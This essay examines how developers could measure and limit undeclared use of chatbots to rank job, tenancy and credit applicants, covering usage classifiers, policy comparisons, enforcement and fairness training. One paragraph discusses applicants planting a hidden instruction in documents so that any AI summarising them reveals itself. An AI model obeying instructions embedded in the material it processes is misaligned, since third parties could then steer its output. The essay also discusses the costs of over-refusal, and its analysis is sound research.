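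Fixed options are better for measuring how common a use is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different groups and that one topic can be split across several groups. Each conversation goes into only one group, although about 10% cover more than one topic. If the letting agent asked for an advert and then pasted in the applications, the whole conversation could be grouped under marketing.

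A developer could instead ask Claude whether the user wants help assessing someone who has applied for a job, a home or a loan, with a separate option for each and one for "none of these". The last option is essential because Anthropic warns that if a question forces Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, it will report problems that don't exist. The developer could also ask how many applicants the conversation covers.

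Checking the answers is harder, since no one reads the conversations behind them. The outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's data, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

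The Stanford group's checks show how limited this validation can be. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each question and compared their labels with a model's. The labels agreed 56% of the time at first, so the researchers reworded the questions until the model matched all their labels on the sampled conversations. That mainly shows the wording fitted those conversations. Even if the model labelled ten new conversations correctly, its true accuracy could still be about 70%.

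### Measuring rare behaviour

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues acknowledge that Clio's grouping method is not useful for finding rare behaviour. A more targeted version can find it better. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) used that version on 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 to study whether conversations with Claude could distort people's beliefs, values or actions.

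A low-cost model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. The researchers then grouped summaries of the behaviour to see what was happening in the serious cases. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, as when Claude confirmed a delusion, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

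This is good evidence that a developer can look for something as rare as undeclared use in decisions about people, but the accuracy figures are less reassuring. The first model missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a model could rate every "moderate" case "severe" and still meet that standard.

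Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm because they usually couldn't observe what users did next. They found some direct evidence of harm, such as users who came back to say they regretted sending a message that Claude had written. A recruiter has much less reason to return and say that the candidate the chatbot recommended was hired. Rejected applicants can't report anything to the chatbot because they were never part of the conversation.

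### What the usage reports count

The main text of Anthropic's June 2026 report gives no figure for how often people ask Claude to assess applicants, tenants or borrowers. It sorts the output of conversations into more than 30 types, including explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). As the report points out, the type of output doesn't show what the output is for. A document could be a shortlist of tenants or a letter to a tenant about a broken boiler.

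A rare use would be easy to overlook in a general report. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) found over 3,000 work tasks, and the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations. Each of the others accounted for an average of about one conversation in 4,000. Even if assessing applicants were twice as common as that average, it would be far from the top of the list.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a public page updated on October 26, doesn't give a figure either. It shows broad topics, such as writing and technical help, and whether users wanted information or wanted ChatGPT to do something. It excludes enterprise accounts. A separate download classifies messages by the work activities in the O*NET database, but the method makes rare activities hard to measure. According to OpenAI's guide to the first version of the data, each month's figures came from a sample of 100,000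 messages. If one message in 2,000 concerned an applicant, the sample would contain about 50 such messages. OpenAI added random noise to protect privacy, rounded shares to three decimal places and combined rare activities under "Other". That share, 0.0005, could therefore appear as 0.001 or zero, or have no entry of its own.

OpenAI's reports on how companies use its models don't seem to answer the question either. TechInformed's account of a working paper on ChatGPT Enterprise lists common tasks such as technical writing, data analysis, legal work and financial or tax tasks. Financial or tax tasks could include assessing a borrower, along with a great deal of ordinary accounting.

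Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025) sorts conversations with Bing Copilot into work activities without knowing the users' occupations. Knowing the occupation would help detect these uses, because a request to "compare these two people" is more likely to be about hiring when it comes from a recruiter. For *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI linked the occupations some US users had given for their business accounts to messages from their individual accounts. It could use the same link to estimate how often human resources staff ask about applicants. The estimate would miss many people in other occupations who do the same, since in each of the study's eight occupation groups, between 11% and 30% of messages involved work normally associated with another group.

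Shao and colleagues classed 56% of the conversations they could assess as consequential or high-stakes. This figure doesn't show how many people were deciding about someone's job, home or loan, though readers could easily mistake it for that missing count. The "consequential" category covers tasks that affect outsiders, are hard to undo or could have a large financial or operational impact within an organisation, so writing a company's press release could qualify. The percentage also leaves out the third of conversations that contained no task to assess.

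The study does not provide a reliable count of forbidden uses either. Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies before sharing the data. Anthropic describes a narrower exclusion, saying it shared most of the results about misuse and withheld only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. Researchers studying hiring would need to settle beforehand what will be withheld, because some of the conversations they want to count might break the policies.

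The reports cover broader questions, so they are not evidence that undeclared use is rare. A developer would have to ask about applicants specifically to get a useful estimate of how common it is.

### What a request leaves out

A developer can easily classify "Rank these CVs for the sales job" as a hiring request, but "Summarise these references" is harder because the user could be a letting agent choosing a tenant, an applicant preparing for an interview or a manager filing papers after the decision. The invented requests below show what a developer could and couldn't learn from the words alone.

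| Request | Likely decision role | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "What should I look for in a tenant?" | Setting criteria | Whether the user has a flat to let |
| "Summarise these references" | Summarising | Whether anyone will use the summary to decide |
| "Score this business plan out of 10" | Scoring | Whether the user is the lender or the borrower |
| "Rank these CVs for the sales job" | Ranking | Whether the recruiter followed the ranking |
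| "Write polite refusals to these 35 people" | Possibly deciding | Who chose the 35 |

Uploaded files can help the developer tell whether a user is choosing between applicants or is an applicant. Forty references for 40 people suggest that the user is making a selection, while three references for one person could belong to the user. But if a letting agent starts a new conversation for each applicant, each conversation contains only one person's files, and the developer can't use the number of people to tell the difference. The developer could link the conversations through the agent's account, but that analysis would be more intrusive.

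A single request can also give the wrong idea of how much the model contributed. If the agent asks for a summary of each file and then rejects everyone whose summary mentions a gap in their rental history, the summaries have largely decided the result, but the developer would record only 40 requests for summaries. Another agent might ask for a ranking and then ignore it.

Shao and colleagues found that users usually reworked Claude's output, and that unmodified use fell to 13% in high-stakes conversations. They note that users may make further edits after the conversation ends. These findings are encouraging for a contract or a report, but less so for a shortlist, because a recruiter can rewrite every sentence of a summary without reconsidering whom to interview.

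Even a perfect classifier couldn't identify which uses are undeclared. The developer can count apparent uses of its model in decisions about people, but someone would have to check the employers' records to find out how many are undeclared.

### Why most flags can be wrong and still be useful

Suppose a developer searches 10 million conversations for people using its chatbot to assess applicants, and one in 2,000 conversations is a real case. Suppose also that its classifier catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published the true rate.

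| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Other conversations | 99,950 | 9,895,050 | 9,995,000 |
| Total | 104,450 | 9,895,550 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 4,500/104,450, or 4.3%, which means about 22 wrong flags for every correct one. The classifier is fairly accurate, but ordinary conversations outnumber the real cases by almost 2,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces many wrong flags.

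This would be a very poor basis for suspending accounts. Many of the wrongly flagged users would probably be job applicants, the people the developer is trying to protect, because their conversations also contain CVs and job descriptions.

For an estimate of how common the use is, the developer doesn't need to know which flags are wrong, only how many. If *f* is the share of conversations flagged, *s* the share of real cases caught and *e* the share of other conversations wrongly flagged, then:

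true rate = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

Here that is (0.010445 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The result is exact because the example supplies the exact error rates. A real developer would have to estimate them, and the result is very sensitive to *e*, the false-flag rate. If the developer believed this rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, it would estimate about 16,200 real cases instead of 5,000. At 1.1%, it would get a negative number.

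Checking a random sample of the flags would be better. If reviewers examined 2,000 of them, they would expect to find about 86 real cases, or 4.3%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. After adjusting for the 10% of cases that the classifier misses, they would estimate a total of about 4,000 to 6,000 real cases, or between one in 2,500 and one in 1,700. That is precise enough to show whether the practice is growing quickly or is much more common in hiring than in lending.

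The developer still needs to know how many cases the classifier misses. If it caught 70% instead of 90%, the same 4,500 correct flags would imply about 6,400 real cases. Searching unflagged conversations at random is impractical, because only about one in 20,000 would be a real case. The developer could test the classifier on conversations from recruiters who volunteered them, although volunteers may write more openly than people hiding something.

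A second classifier could make the flags more accurate. If it had the same error rates and processed only the 104,450 flagged conversations, it would keep 4,050 real cases and about 1,000 others, for a precision of roughly 80%. But this assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. Both could easily misclassify a job applicant who pastes in a CV and asks "Would you hire this person?" Even at 80% precision, a developer that acted on every flag would treat about 1,000 users unfairly.

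### Detection from outside

An employer's network logs show only that somebody visited a chatbot's website. Monitoring software on work computers can capture more, but not what staff type on their own phones. An employer with a business account may be able to export the conversations, depending on the plan. It could then compare them with its hiring records, which the developer can't do.

Employers can also ask their staff, ideally with a promise not to punish anyone who answers honestly. The Victorian child protection department got very few replies when it asked for examples of safe use.

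Court discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, can connect the prompt with the decision. Discovery made ChatGPT's role in the cancelled humanities grants public. In a rejected applicant's case, the recruiter's chat history could show the instructions, the files and the model's reply, while the employer's emails could show who got the interview. But the applicant would have to sue first, and the recruiter may have deleted the chat history or used an account that the employer can't open.

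Applicants or researchers could in principle put a harmless marker in a document, such as a line asking any AI model to use an unusual word in its summary. If the employer's reply contained the word, software had probably processed the application. A missing word would prove nothing, because the model might ignore the instruction or the recruiter might delete the word. The marker also wouldn't show whether the software was a general chatbot or a declared screening product, and a real applicant who tried it could be rejected for tampering with the process.

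### Privacy and published totals

Applicants have the strongest claim to privacy here, since they never agreed to have their payslips and references put into a chatbot. Monitoring means a model processes those documents again for a purpose the applicants don't know about. Users may also object, since they share medical, legal and personal matters with the same chatbot. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues acknowledge that people could find a system like Clio invasive even with its safeguards.

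The usual reply to privacy concerns is that analysts need only aggregate statistics. Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the pilot's results, and they identified none in two weeks. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used a local copy of Clio and synthetic chats to show that aggregate summaries can leak private details. The paper disputes Anthropic's view that such an attack is impractical.

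That disagreement is mainly about written descriptions of groups of conversations. Measuring undeclared use requires much less detail. A developer could publish 15 numbers every few months, one for each of the five decision roles in each of hiring, tenancy and credit. Adding random noise, as OpenAI does to its statistics, could limit what anyone could infer from those numbers about a single message. An outsider would learn almost nothing about a particular letting agent or applicant from a total of about 5,000 conversations out of 10 million.

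The stronger worry is that the company could use the same system for other purposes. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it switches off the minimum group sizes and can link results to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff may view them. Users have to trust the company to keep this use separate from the statistical project. A developer could make that easier by separating the project from enforcement, deleting the individual labels after adding them up, and letting outside auditors check that it has done so.

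With those protections, there is a good case for publishing totals, because the model has already processed the applications and a few noisy counts add little risk. The totals would mostly cover consumer accounts unless business customers agreed to take part, so they would still miss an agency with a zero-retention contract or a landlord running a downloaded model.

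## Whether developers can limit these uses

A developer that finds people using its chatbot to choose tenants can forbid the practice, train the model to respond differently or change what the product allows. Almost nobody has published evidence on how these measures affect recruiters, letting agents or loan officers. Usage policies depend heavily on users' honesty, while changes to the model also affect people who have never read a policy.

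### What the usage policies require

A usage policy is a set of rules that people accept when they use a developer's models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include housing, employment and credit. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans automated decisions made without human supervision that harm people's rights in these fields. Neither company requires users to tell an applicant that AI was involved.

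Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets additional requirements for using Claude to screen or rank job candidates, rank or refuse rental applications, and approve loans or assess creditworthiness. Someone with relevant training or experience must review Claude's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. The user must also tell the applicant that AI produced the recommendation, but need not say which AI.

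The rules for open-weight models, which anyone can download, are looser. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans discrimination and other unlawful or harmful conduct in employment, credit and housing, but doesn't require human review. The Chinese company Moonshot AI requires users of its Kimi K3 model to obey the law. Its licence has more specific commercial terms, and Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that a company selling access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group's revenue passes $20 million in 12 months.

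| Developer | Rule on employment, housing and credit | Human review | Telling the applicant | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowed on conditions | Required, by a qualified person | Required | Covered, but some government customers can agree different terms |
| OpenAI | No automated high-stakes actions without review | Required | Not required | Covered, but OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners |
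| Google | No harmful automated decisions without supervision | Required | Not required | No general exemption, but the policy covers only products that refer to it |
| Meta (Llama 4) | No discrimination or unlawful or harmful conduct | Not required | Not required | Covered |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K3) | Use must be lawful | None apparent | None apparent | Covered, with extra terms for large sellers of access |

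Anthropic has loosened and then tightened its rules on these uses. An older policy banned automated decisions about employment and housing, including leases and home loans. The company later allowed them with safeguards, and in 2025 its *Usage policy update* limited those safeguards to output that consumers see. A recruiter who ranked candidates for her own use could have argued that she was exempt. She can't argue that under the current policy, which applies to anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but this one effectively creates a new rule for that recruiter.

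Google's wording has become more permissive. An older version of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibited automated decisions in these fields without mentioning human supervision. The current version prohibits them only when they are made without human supervision and have a harmful effect. Google may always have intended the narrower ban, since its *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* presented the rewrite as a simplification with no new policies.

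Allowing a use on conditions could create legal risk for developers in the EU. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, even a ban in the terms of service may not always be enough to exclude a purpose. A rule that lets recruiters rank candidates after human review may be weaker still, because it permits the use.

### The letting agent under two policies

The letting agent with 40 applications would face quite different rules under Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. The table gives a plausible reading of both, but neither company has confirmed that reading.

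| Decision role | Under Anthropic's policy | Under OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Exempt, because the list concerns no specific person | Allowed |
| Summarising | Exempt if it only informs the agent's own analysis | Allowed |
| Scoring | Needs review and disclosure if the scores determine a ranking | Allowed if a person reviews the scores |
| Ranking | Needs review and disclosure | Allowed with review, but unclear for the 35 whose files nobody opens |
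| Deciding | Needs review and disclosure, so sending refusals unread breaks the policy | Banned without human review |

The exemption for summaries is the largest gap. Anthropic exempts internal drafting, summarising and analysis that isn't the final recommendation. A summary that mentions an applicant's year with her parents but omits her excellent reference could lose her the flat without triggering either requirement. The exemption still makes sense for most office work, because a rule requiring disclosure for every summary would cover a great many harmless ones.

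It is also unclear who counts as qualified. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field. An experienced letting agent would qualify, but a landlord letting a first flat might have neither the training nor the experience. Under a strict reading, that landlord could not act on Claude's ranking at all.

Other clauses could apply more broadly than the ones about housing and jobs. Anthropic bans scoring people on their trustworthiness without their consent or notification, which could cover a tenant score based on references. OpenAI bans evaluating people on their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". Taken literally, that would stop a recruiter from asking ChatGPT whether a candidate seems conscientious, even if she then read the whole application. OpenAI probably meant to ban social scoring, but a recruiter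 trying to comply couldn't be sure.

Anthropic's disclosure rule is more useful to applicants than another layer of review. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people given severely biased recommendations mostly followed them, so a reviewer can easily approve a biased shortlist in good faith. An applicant who knows that AI was involved can at least ask what it did. But the rule is part of a contract between Anthropic and the user, which the applicant normally can't enforce. An employee who hides their use of a chatbot from their employer is unlikely to tell applicants about it.

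### Enforcing the policies

None of these developers seems to have published an example or a count of cases in which it warned or suspended someone for using its model to choose applicants. A help page on Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a combination of automated systems and human review. Anthropic named influence operations, weapons development and surveillance as the kinds of misuse that informed its 2026 changes. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations, but a rejected applicant would first have to know that the landlord used Llama.

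Developers find these uses hard to limit mainly because most breaches happen outside the conversation. If a recruiter asks Claude to rank 300 CVs, she complies with the policy only if she reviews the result properly and tells the candidates. The conversation could be identical whether or not she does.

Anthropic's policy now lets the company act when it only suspects a violation, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). The 2025 version allowed it to restrict access if it learned of a violation. The new version also adds warnings and limits as possible responses.

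Suspending accounts on suspicion would punish many job applicants whom a classifier had mistaken for recruiters. A short notice would do them much less harm. It could begin "If you are assessing someone else" and remind the user to read the files and tell the applicants that AI was used. With the illustrative classifier described earlier, the notice would appear in about 1% of conversations. Job applicants could ignore it, but recruiters could too, and nobody seems to have measured how many recruiters would.

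According to its changelog, OpenAI required other companies to register the applications they built on its models until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring for violations. It released ChatGPT three weeks later. Registration gave OpenAI a record of what other companies had built, but it wouldn't have caught a recruiter typing into ChatGPT because it didn't cover individual conversations. Developers could collect similar information through business accounts today. An administrator who ticked a box for recruitment could receive the model's test results and advice on using them. This would help employers who have never thought about the issue, but not those whose staff use private accounts.

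Enforcement is easier when the model takes the final step itself. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* tells users of ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on websites, not to make automated decisions about credit, employment or housing without human involvement. OpenAI's main policy, *Usage policies* (2025), referred to high-stakes "decisions", while the current version refers to "actions" and includes submissions and transactions. If ChatGPT were about to send 39 refusals, OpenAI could make it stop and ask the letting agent to approve each one. The letting agent might approve all 39 in a minute without opening a file, but OpenAI would have a record of the approvals and how quickly they were given.

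### What a model does when someone asks it to choose

Developers also try to train models to follow their rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that many developers use training on human feedback partly to make forbidden output less likely. Meta's report on Llama 2, for instance, listed discrimination among the risks that this training was meant to reduce. But training a model to avoid hateful text may do little to change how it ranks CVs, because a ranking can be biased without containing any offensive words.

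No developer seems to publish how often its models refuse, warn or comply when a user asks them to choose among applicants. The bias tests suggest that models often comply. The rental test's results contain all 5,760 planned ratings, so either no model refused or the researcher replaced the refusals with new attempts.

Those tests are weak evidence about warnings, however, because the prompts asked for only a number. A request in ordinary words lets the model add a caution or ask a question. A developer could measure how its model responds to such requests by writing 400 for each of the five decision roles in each area (hiring, tenancy and credit), or 6,000 in all. It would then sort the replies into refusals, answers with a warning, plain answers and requests for more information. With 400 requests, the margin of error on each rate is at most about five percentage points. The developer should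 also repeat the requests with different names, because a model that refused more often to assess Black applicants would be treating them differently even if its scores were fair.

A low refusal rate is not necessarily a bad result. If a model refuses to pick five of 40 applicants, the letting agent still has to choose from the 40 files in an afternoon. The agent may read them more carefully, or may take the first five that look respectable. Human selection can also be biased, as the field experiments with fictitious résumés showed.

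A more useful reply would start from what the landlord needs, which is someone who can pay the rent and will look after the flat. Income and references are therefore relevant, but two years of continuous renting probably isn't. The model could then help the agent by comparing each application with the same requirements and showing where it found each fact, without giving a ranking that looks more certain than it is. It could also decline to judge anyone by race, religion or another protected trait, and explain that it can't verify a payslip or predict how a tenant will behave.

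Some evidence supports parts of this approach. In Anthropic's 2023 study, instructions to disregard protected characteristics greatly reduced Claude 2.0's discrimination, and a developer could train a model to disregard them without being told. But Karvonen and Marks found that a similar instruction failed once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. Checking applications one requirement at a time also works only if the model can notice missing qualifications. The weakest model in the audit by Roy and colleagues overlooked most of them, so a recruiter relying on its checklist would have missed them too.

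A checklist makes errors easier to find than a single score does, because the recruiter can check each qualification against the CV. But it could also look so thorough that the recruiter doesn't check. No study seems to have compared the two with real recruiters, so the case for the checklist rests on how it works rather than on measured results.

Declining to use protected traits also takes some judgement. If a disabled applicant asks for a flat without stairs, the model should help the agent find one, which it can't do if it deletes every mention of disability. Ignoring a trait also doesn't remove its influence. In the mortgage test by Agarwal and colleagues, changing only the neighbourhood produced large gaps.

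### Refusals that reach the wrong people

Refusing every request that resembles applicant selection would block much legitimate help. A job applicant may paste in a CV and ask whether an employer would hire this person. A charity may want to compare the refusal letters its clients have received. An employer may ask the model to check a shortlist for unfair criteria, which developers should encourage. In the earlier example, a developer that refused every flagged request would turn away almost 100,000 ordinary conversations to stop 4,500 real cases.

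Some of those 4,500 users would also continue. They could reword the request or switch to another company's chatbot, which might be worse for applicants. Suppose 100 recruiters, each assessing the same number of people, use a model with a one-point gap between two groups. If refusals stop 60 of them and the other 40 switch to a model with a three-point gap, the total disadvantage rises by a fifth. These numbers are invented, but the test of 14 hiring models found gaps that differed by this much. The developer's own figures might still improve, because it would no longer receive the requests.

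Refusal is easier to defend when a request is openly discriminatory. If a landlord asks for the best applicants who aren't Muslim, the model can refuse to apply that condition and offer to compare all the applicants on income and references. The request makes the user's purpose clear, so the developer is much less likely to block a legitimate user.

### What training can fix

A developer can train a model to treat matched applications alike. It would generate pairs that differ only in the name, have the model score both, and add a penalty to the training objective:

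penalty = *λ*(*s*ᴬ − *s*ᴮ)²

Here *s*ᴬ and *s*ᴮ are the two scores, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty relative to the other aims of training. Squaring the differences keeps them from cancelling out across applications. If Emily scores 71 and Lakisha 69 on one application, and Emily 64 and Lakisha 66 on another, the average gap is zero. But the squared gap is 4 for each pair, so training would still push the model to correct both. A developer that trained only on the average gap could end up with a model like gpt-oss-120b, whose arbitrary decisions almost cancelled out.

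The model could also bring the penalty to zero by scoring everyone 50. To prevent that, the developer has to train it to recognise qualifications at the same time, and check that it still can.

This kind of training can correct only the differences the developer chose to measure. A model that scores Emily and Lakisha equally may still treat a 30-year-old and a 62-year-old differently. Training can also create differences, as it did for older candidates in the study by Bone and colleagues. Karvonen and Marks's change to a model's activations acts more directly on the model's internal processing, but it too covers only the groups chosen in advance.

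Some differences in treatment are hard to classify as errors. A career break may suggest motherhood, but it also means less recent experience. Training the model to ignore the break would help many women, but an employer might reasonably want to know about it. The developer would be deciding for thousands of employers whether the break should count. Training also can't fix an irrelevant requirement, so a model could treat every name identically and still reject everyone who has lived with their parents.

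Training is almost the only way developers can limit how downloaded models are used. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces the model card, the document that accompanies a model, for a Meta system released in August 2026 that runs offline on a well-equipped home computer. Meta can't show a notice to someone running the model this way or suspend their account. The card prohibits unlawful use and refers to a usage policy, but Stanford CRFM points out that a model card is not an enforceable contract. A landlord who gives the model 40 rental applications will get whatever response Meta trained it to give, unless someone has retrained it, which the licence allows.

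The same card shows that developers can train models for this restraint. Meta trained Muse Glimmer to recognise sensitive information and use no more of it than necessary. A model trained this way might leave an applicant's divorce out of a summary. The training was only partly successful. Muse Glimmer had a 26.4% violation rate on CI Memories, a test of whether a model reveals personal information where it shouldn't. Of the two similar models Meta compared it with, one did better and the other much worse.

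### What an employer can switch off

Business accounts usually let an administrator decide who has access and which features they can use, such as file uploads or connections to other software. Depending on the plan, the administrator may also be able to keep or export conversations. These controls apply to a feature whatever it is used for. Turning off file uploads would stop a recruiter from uploading 300 CVs, but it would also stop the accounts department from uploading a spreadsheet, and the recruiter could still paste in text.

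Logs are more precise, because an employer can search them for CVs and then ask the recruiter what happened. But they also create a new collection of applicants' personal data and let managers read what staff type. An employer could reduce both problems by searching only for applicant documents, limiting who sees the results and deleting them after the check. It should tell staff about this in advance. Some will then switch to using their phones, but others may ask for an approved way to do the work.

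These controls suit an agency that bought a chatbot to write letters and never recorded that staff also use it to sort tenants. They do almost nothing to stop unapproved use on private accounts, and the order to block chatbots in Victoria's child protection service has the same weakness. They are useless for a private landlord, who would be both the administrator and the user.

### Who should have the duty to test

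The argument for putting the duty on deployers starts with their knowledge of the job and the applicants. An employer can also ask how much weight the recruiter gave the chatbot's answer, and later find out whether the person hired performed well. A developer could test a model on thousands of made-up applications for accounting jobs and still miss a line in a café owner's prompt that excludes every applicant with children.

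Deployers also choose to use the model and benefit from it, and discrimination law already makes them responsible for the result. If developers had to test every foreseeable use, the cost would fall on everyone who builds a general model, including small companies that give theirs away. Meta takes roughly this position in the model card for Muse Glimmer, where it recommends that developers who build on the model create evaluation data for their own use case and do their own safety testing.

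The first argument for relying on developers is scale. The full set of tests described earlier could cost about $2,800. If 10,000 letting agencies each ran it on the same model, they could spend about $28 million to learn much the same thing. Most agencies wouldn't know how to run the tests. They would also have to start again whenever the model changed, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 ten weeks after publishing the system card for Fable 5.1.

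A deployer that found a bias against older applicants could stop using the chatbot, but other employers would keep using it, unaware of the bias. A duty on deployers also achieves nothing when the organisation doesn't know the chatbot is in use.

This disagreement depends largely on whether a model behaves similarly for different users. If it does, a letting agent can learn nearly everything about the model's bias from one test by the developer. If small details of the prompt change the result, the agent needs to test the model in their own setup. The evidence is mixed. Claude 2.0's results were consistent across several prompt styles, but Karvonen and Marks found that results depended heavily on details about the employer.

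It makes sense for developers and deployers to divide the work. Developers would test how a model generally makes decisions before releasing it, and publish the results for each group and decision role, including the prompts that produced the largest gaps. Deployers would record what they use the model for and check their own criteria. Large employers would also test their own prompts.

A small agency could run a much simpler check by reading some of the files that the chatbot rejected. If the chatbot rejected 35 applicants and five of them should have been on the shortlist, an agent who picked ten of the 35 files at random and read them carefully would have an 84% chance of finding at least one of the five. Finding one mistake would be a good reason to read the rest. This check needs no statistics and takes perhaps an hour.

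This division of work still misses people who hide their use of a model, because they will neither record it nor look up test results. Developers therefore have to do their half first, without waiting for deployers to be ready. They can also build the most important finding into the model's replies. If tests show that a model's rankings favour whoever is listed first, the developer could have it mention this when someone pastes in 40 applications, or have it compare the applications in several orders before answering.

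Outsiders need to be able to check what developers publish. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", but the same policy permits research, model evaluation and benchmarking. A matched-application test is probably benchmarking, since it consists of ordinary requests and doesn't try to defeat any safeguard. A cautious university lawyer might still hesitate to approve one, and OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the policy that explicitly permits these tests.
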